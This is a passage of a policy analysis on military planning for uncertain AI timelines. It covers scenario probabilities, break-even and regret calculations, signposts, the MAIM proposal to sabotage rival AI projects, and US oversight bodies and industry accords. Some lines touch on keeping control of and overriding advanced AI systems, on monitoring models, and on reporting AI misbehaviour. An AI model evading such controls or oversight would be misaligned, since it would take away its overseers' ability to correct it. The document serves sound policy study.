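| Slowdown | Money, power, chips or new ideas run short | Today's abilities spread to more states and criminals | 5–35% |
| Deliberate pause | Governments or companies stop the largest training runs | The same spread, plus a risk of secret projects | 2–15% |

Only the first range is based on published forecasts. It includes Ege Erdil's 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo's figure of more than 50%, with room on either side in case both are wrong in the same direction. A planning staff would have to estimate the other three ranges itself. The probabilities chosen from the four ranges must also add up to 100%, so someone who puts rapid acceleration at 60% cannot put steady progress above 40%.

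Many forecasts of a singularity soon assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. A forecaster who gives rapid acceleration a 50% chance on that assumption, and thinks there is a 10% chance of a pause that would prevent it, puts the overall chance at 45%. The correction is small here but would be large if a pause became likely.

Even if every large training run stopped tomorrow, hackers would still have today's cheap models and known weaknesses to exploit, so neither a slowdown nor a pause would bring safety.

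### Decisions that cannot wait

A decision is urgent if carrying it out takes longer than the warning is likely to last. Li and colleagues describe an ideal observer who sees every 10% improvement in AI software as it happens. On average, that observer would have 5.6 months left once the acceleration was clear, and real observers would have less. Preparations that take more than about half a year therefore have to start before anyone can prove they are needed.

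That covers most work on old networks, hiring specialists who need security clearance, and getting approval for secure computing sites. It does not cover orders to disconnect a system or stop using a particular model, which commanders can give in a day if somebody has already decided who may give them. The exercise excludes new ships and aircraft altogether, because an average American programme started now would deliver nothing usable until the late 2030s.

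One American timetable shows how easily defence preparations can come too late. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a team to assess its AI models. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) note in *The NDAA* that the team has until June 2027 to finish its assessment method and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's major AI systems. If the AI Futures Project is right, a superhuman AI researcher will probably exist before the second deadline. The law leaves out systems still in research and counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, so a very powerful model with a few dozen users could escape the requirement. The team could reduce the problem by assessing the newest models first with a rough method and refining the method later.

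### A break-even calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hedge costs $2 billion and would avert a loss of $50 billion if rapid acceleration happens. The hedge saves money on average if the probability of rapid acceleration is higher than the cost divided by the loss averted, which here is 2 ÷ 50, or 4%.

At a probability of 10%, the hedge is worth $3 billion more than it costs (0.1 × 50 − 2). At 60%, it is worth $28 billion more. A planner can therefore justify the hedge without deciding whether Erdil or Kokotajlo is right, because both of their probabilities are well above the 4% at which it breaks even. It is more useful to debate whether the estimates of the cost and the loss are realistic.

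The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the hedge works only half the time, it rises to 8%. If the loss is $5 billion instead of $50 billion, the threshold rises to 40%, which is high enough for the dispute between forecasters to matter. If the hedge would save $1 billion in every scenario, for example by stopping ordinary hackers, its net cost halves and the threshold falls to 2%.

The planner needs more than the break-even point to decide when to act. Suppose the planner could instead spend $0.2 billion on preparation now and another $1.9 billion only if a warning sign appears. Assume the sign appears in time in 80% of cases where rapid acceleration is coming, and falsely in 10% of the others.

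| Probability of rapid acceleration | Net gain from building the hedge now | Net gain from preparing and waiting for the sign |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −$1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| 10% | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 30% | $13.0 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 60% | $28.0 billion | $22.8 billion |

Waiting is better if the probability is below about 14%, because the planner usually avoids the main expense. Above that, building now is better, because the sign comes too late in one case in five and the expected loss from those cases exceeds what waiting saves. So the choice here depends on whether the probability is 10% or 60%. But building now when the true figure is 10% wastes about $0.5 billion, while waiting when it is 60% forgoes $5.2 billion, so a planner who cannot choose between the two figures should build.

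The calculation also does not show which hedges to buy when the budget covers only a few. Dozens of proposals could clear a 4% threshold, and planners would then have to rank them by the gain from each extra dollar.

### Where the calculation fails

The loss is the easiest number to invent, because an official who wants a $2 billion programme can imagine a $50 billion disaster for it to prevent. It is safer to start with the lowest probability anyone on the staff will defend and calculate how large the loss would have to be. If that probability is 10%, the programme must avert a loss of at least $20 billion to justify its cost. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, one of the costliest on record, at more than $10 billion. The programme's supporters would therefore have to explain how it would save one country about twice as much as NotPetya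 cost the world. They may have a good answer, but people who would not run the programme should check it.

Tiny probabilities cause a different failure. A catastrophe that destroyed $100 trillion of value, roughly a year of the world's output, would justify spending $100 million if its probability were one in a million and $10 billion if it were one in ten thousand. Nobody has evidence that could tell those two probabilities apart, so the amount depends entirely on a guess. An opponent could also justify doing nothing by claiming an equally small chance that the hedge itself causes the catastrophe. This objection is weak against the scenarios above, since even a sceptical economist gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance before 2029, but it is much stronger against a proposal that needs a long chain of unlikely events.

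A hedge fails most dangerously when it provokes a rival. Suppose the $2 billion programme also raises the chance of a $500 billion war by one percentage point. That adds $5 billion to its expected cost and raises the break-even probability from 4% to 14%. A five-point increase in the chance of war raises it to 54%. Above 9.6 points, the programme's expected cost exceeds its expected benefit even if rapid acceleration is certain. Planners usually leave out the added risk of war because it depends on what a foreign government will think, which is hard to estimate.

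### Finding an option that holds up everywhere

Planners who distrust their own probabilities can compare options by regret, which is how much worse an option turns out than the best choice for the scenario that happens. The table shows illustrative totals of spending plus damage, in billions of dollars.

| Option | Rapid acceleration | Steady fast progress | Slowdown | Pause | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
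| Change nothing | 60 | 20 | 6 | 8 | 40 |
| Secure networks and prepare | 25 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Crash programme to win an AI race | 20 | 35 | 32 | 40 | 32 |

Securing networks is not the cheapest choice under rapid acceleration or in a slowdown, but it never costs much more than the cheapest. The crash programme would have a lower expected cost than securing networks only if rapid acceleration were more than about 82% likely, well above the top of the range in the scenarios.

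The method ignores probability, so one extreme scenario can decide the result even if it is barely possible. It is best to use the method as a check on the break-even figures and to be suspicious when the two disagree.

The Pentagon's strategy comes closer to planning for a single scenario. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first warfighting force" in a January 2026 memo and described AI adoption as a race, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Basumallik and colleagues quote his view that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what its developers intend. Hegseth's claim is doubtful as a general rule. In a slowdown, the armed forces would gain less by hurrying, and under rapid acceleration they would rely on much more capable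 systems, whose failures could do much more harm. The claim may hold for routine office software, where delay is a disadvantage in every scenario and errors usually do little harm.

### What to do now, what to prepare and what to avoid

Some measures are worth their cost in all four scenarios. Cyber defence is the clearest example, because attacks are already rising and many of the weaknesses are old. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes an exercise the US Army held at the Pentagon in April, where officers and companies worked through the use of AI in defending networks and looked for gaps in policy. Such an exercise is cheap and can show, before an emergency, who lacks the authority to act.

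Protecting AI models from theft also helps in every scenario. During rapid acceleration, a rival could catch up within days by stealing a model, and during a pause, a thief could keep developing AI that everyone else had agreed not to develop. The 2026 defence act required the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states, according to Lawfare. Another section requires security standards for the department's AI contractors, covering risks such as disloyal employees and tampering with training data.

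Technical staff are harder to find than money. The Pentagon office in charge of the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to an audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). People who can test AI systems are useful whether progress is fast or slow, and nobody can train them in the few months a warning might allow.

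Other measures are worth preparing without carrying them out:

- contracts that would give the armed forces emergency access to several companies' models
- approved sites and power connections for secure computing, without the chips
- plans to run essential services with networks disconnected
- methods for checking that another country is keeping to a pause
- draft orders limiting what AI systems may do without a person's approval

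The chips are the expensive part of a computing site and lose value quickly, so it makes sense to buy them last. The approvals take longer to get and stay useful for longer.

A few measures do badly in most scenarios. A country that cancelled conventional weapons because it expected AI to make them obsolete would be weaker for a decade if it was wrong, and possibly even if it was right. Relying on a single company's model makes it hard to switch when a better one appears or the model proves faulty. Giving AI systems authority over nuclear weapons would save a few minutes but add a catastrophic risk. On present evidence, threatening to attack a rival's AI projects would also do badly in most scenarios, although serious people have argued for it.

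### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for managing an AI race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, using anything from covert hacking to physical attacks on data centres. Since each state knows that the others would do this, none has much reason to make such a bid.

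They present MAIM partly as a description of how governments would behave anyway. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent advantage. They argue that governments will be tempted to sabotage rivals whether or not anyone approves, so they would do better to agree on rules that make this less dangerous. This is the most persuasive part of the case, because even a government that shared James Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike might not want to risk being wrong.

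The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on how well each side can observe the other. A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly invisible. *Superintelligence Strategy*'s scheme requires a state to notice a dangerous project in time and leave harmless ones alone. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that both the United States and China are likely to fail at this, either by missing a real advance or by attacking ordinary activity. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point finds much of value in Cold War thinking but also lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the analogy's main limits.

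A calculation with invented figures shows how serious the second error could be. Suppose that a rival makes a bid for dominance in 5% of years, that spies detect 80% of these bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Real bids would then produce alarms in 4% of years, and false alarms would occur in 9.5%. About seven in ten alarms would be false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly be attacking projects that were not bids for dominance.

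The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage would stop a project for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence could slow AI down but probably not halt it permanently. A destroyed data centre takes a year or more to replace, but its owner still has the researchers, the algorithms and any copies of the model. To stop a software intelligence explosion, an attacker would have to find and disable most of the existing chips.

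Better security would make the scheme more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. Yet governments have good reasons to protect models from theft in every scenario. The location of data centres adds to the danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors want them far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, but companies in the United States are building most of their large sites near cities.

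Deterrence has one real advantage over a race because it would slow both sides instead of speeding them up. *Against racing to AGI* therefore treats it as worth considering if strong evidence appeared that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was close. The forecaster Peter Wildeford is more doubtful in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. On balance, MAIM is more convincing as a warning about what frightened governments might do than as a policy to adopt. A planner can act on the warning without making any threats, by protecting domestic AI projects against sabotage and keeping a line open to explain accidents to rivals. In his letter, Banks asks the Pentagon to study the defensive half of this, including how China might disable or corrupt American AI development.

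### Signposts

A signpost is an observable event or measurement, chosen in advance, that triggers a change of plan. Choosing it in advance matters because people already committed to a plan tend to explain away bad news. Each signpost needs a numerical threshold, an action and an official who must take it. The thresholds below are starting points for discussion.

| What to watch | Threshold | Points to | Who can see it |
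|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research at a leading company | At least 3 times the 2024–25 rate in two quarterly assessments running | Rapid acceleration | The company and evaluators it lets in |
| Time between an AI system and the successor it helped to build | Halves twice in a year | Rapid acceleration | The company |
| Pace of AI research at a leading company | Stays between 1.5 and 2.5 times the 2024–25 rate for a year | Steady fast progress | The company and evaluators it lets in |
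| Computing power at the largest single site | Takes over 14 months to double, instead of seven | Slowdown | Anyone with satellite images and planning records |
| Leading AI companies' revenue | Grows by less than half in a year | Slowdown | Investors, a few months late |
| Limits on large training runs | The United States and China both accept inspections | Deliberate pause | Everyone, except for secret violations |
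| Hacking tests with active defenders | A model takes over the network in most runs | Greater cyber danger in any scenario | Government testers |

A single reading of 3 could be an error, since METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic was also compatible with a factor of 3. Repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a planner who checks every quarter for two years has a 34% chance of at least one. Requiring two alarms in a row cuts that chance to under 2%.

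The second check takes three months, though, which could be more than half of the warning time. A sensible compromise is to take cheap, reversible actions at the first alarm, such as recalling specialists and tightening access to models, and to keep expensive ones for the second.

Outsiders can fairly easily see the signposts for a slowdown, but most of those for rapid acceleration are inside companies. METR gained access by invitation and could publish only part of its evidence. A planner who relied on public information would probably know a lot about construction and sales but little about rapid acceleration, the development that calls for the fastest response.

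President Trump signed an order in June 2026 asking companies to give the American government a month with advanced models before publishing them, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Early access is useful for testing hacking ability but much less useful for detecting an acceleration in research, because a company can use a model internally for months before deciding to release it, or never release it.

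A bipartisan Senate bill would go further by creating new reporting requirements for the Pentagon's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The Pentagon could also write such requirements into its contracts. A short, confidential quarterly report on the pace of research and the time between successive systems would cover the first three signposts in the table and reveal few technical secrets.

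Foreign projects are harder to follow. Banks suggests finding hidden data centres by tracking power, cooling, chip shipments and building patterns. This could work for new construction, because a site large enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a city. But it would reveal almost nothing about a rival that found better algorithms for the chips it already had.

### What the United States has done

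The most relevant American institution is one that few people have heard of. Section 1535 of the 2026 defence act ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead it together, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives it a broad list of duties:

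- write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI
- analyse where AI is heading over several time horizons
- assess what adversaries may do with AI and how to counter it
- study how advanced AI would affect military networks, doctrine, training and budgets
- work out how commanders could keep control of such systems and override them

This is close to the planning that disputed forecasts call for, but the committee's procedures are much weaker than its duties. It only has to meet once every three months, send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. It disbands at the end of 2027, when several forecasters think it would be needed most. Basumallik and colleagues point out that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due, and that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own.

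They found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed or had met. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that the Pentagon did nothing. The report will be better evidence. A serious one would give probabilities, identify the signposts that would change the department's plans and specify who has to act on them. A list of technologies to monitor would satisfy the law but would not help anyone make decisions.

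The more visible changes in autumn 2026 were mostly to names rather than plans. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order changed no regulations and marked no technical milestone. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office then became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes and partnerships would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner", according to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*.

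The new name can still mislead planners, because an American official document may now use "super intelligence" for a program that sorts invoices. Anyone who compares forecasts with government papers has to check which meaning applies. Officials have also been harder to identify since the name changed. The office's new website lists two and no longer names the others, and the Pentagon would not tell Vincent who runs Maven, its main AI system for command and intelligence.

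| Action | Date | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | Law enacted December 2025 | Requires a plan for AGI; the report is due in January 2027 |
| Hegseth's AI strategy | January 2026 | Puts speed of adoption first |
| Order on advanced AI and security | June 2026 | Asks for early access to models and gives priority to AI in cyber defence |
| "Super intelligence" order | September 2026 | Official vocabulary |
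| White House accord with AI companies | September 2026 | Voluntary promises about controls and audits |
| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | Starts a risk report and an incident-reporting system |
| Super Intelligence Office | By November 2026 | The name of an existing office |

The accord has more substance than the new vocabulary. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on the same day as the order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection: controls that monitor what models can do during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. If companies kept these promises, outside auditors would be well placed to observe the signposts that governments cannot see.

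But the accord creates no legal duty, and Trump called it only morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but described it as just "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that companies were accepting responsibility. The published terms do not oblige auditors to tell the government that research is speeding up. Planners should count the accord as a possible source of information, not as an existing safeguard.

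The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to Trump and his chief of staff, could turn some of this into policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology, so its deadline is 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the steering committee's report is due. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of risks to infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of AI models.

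Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force's leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but that their first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. As described so far, the system would cover AI misbehaviour but not accelerating AI research. The Force still has time to include the research, which would take little extra effort.

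### China and American allies

Much less is public about Chinese planning. China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of leading the world in the field by 2030, and its 2019 defence white paper predicted that warfare would become increasingly "intelligent". Both documents predate today's models, treat AI as something to adopt, and contain no plan for an intelligence explosion. They are poor evidence of what Chinese officials now discuss in private.

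In his letter, Banks asks whether the Pentagon can predict what Chinese models will do before their release, whether Chinese leaders are aiming for rapid self-improvement, and how anyone would detect that they were close to it. He also says that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised much of the American national security community in 2025. Planners should therefore consider a wide range of estimates of China's position, from a comfortable American lead to a much smaller one, because wrongly assuming either could be harmful.

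Britain has focused on observation. Its AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and National Cyber Security Centre let it see some signposts that most governments cannot. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, which should help its commanders use current AI but does not prepare them for a sudden advance.

Most allies have no leading AI company and little power to demand information from American ones. An agreement to share test results and early warnings would probably help them more than another national AI strategy. They would need it in place before an emergency, because the United States might be least willing to share during one.
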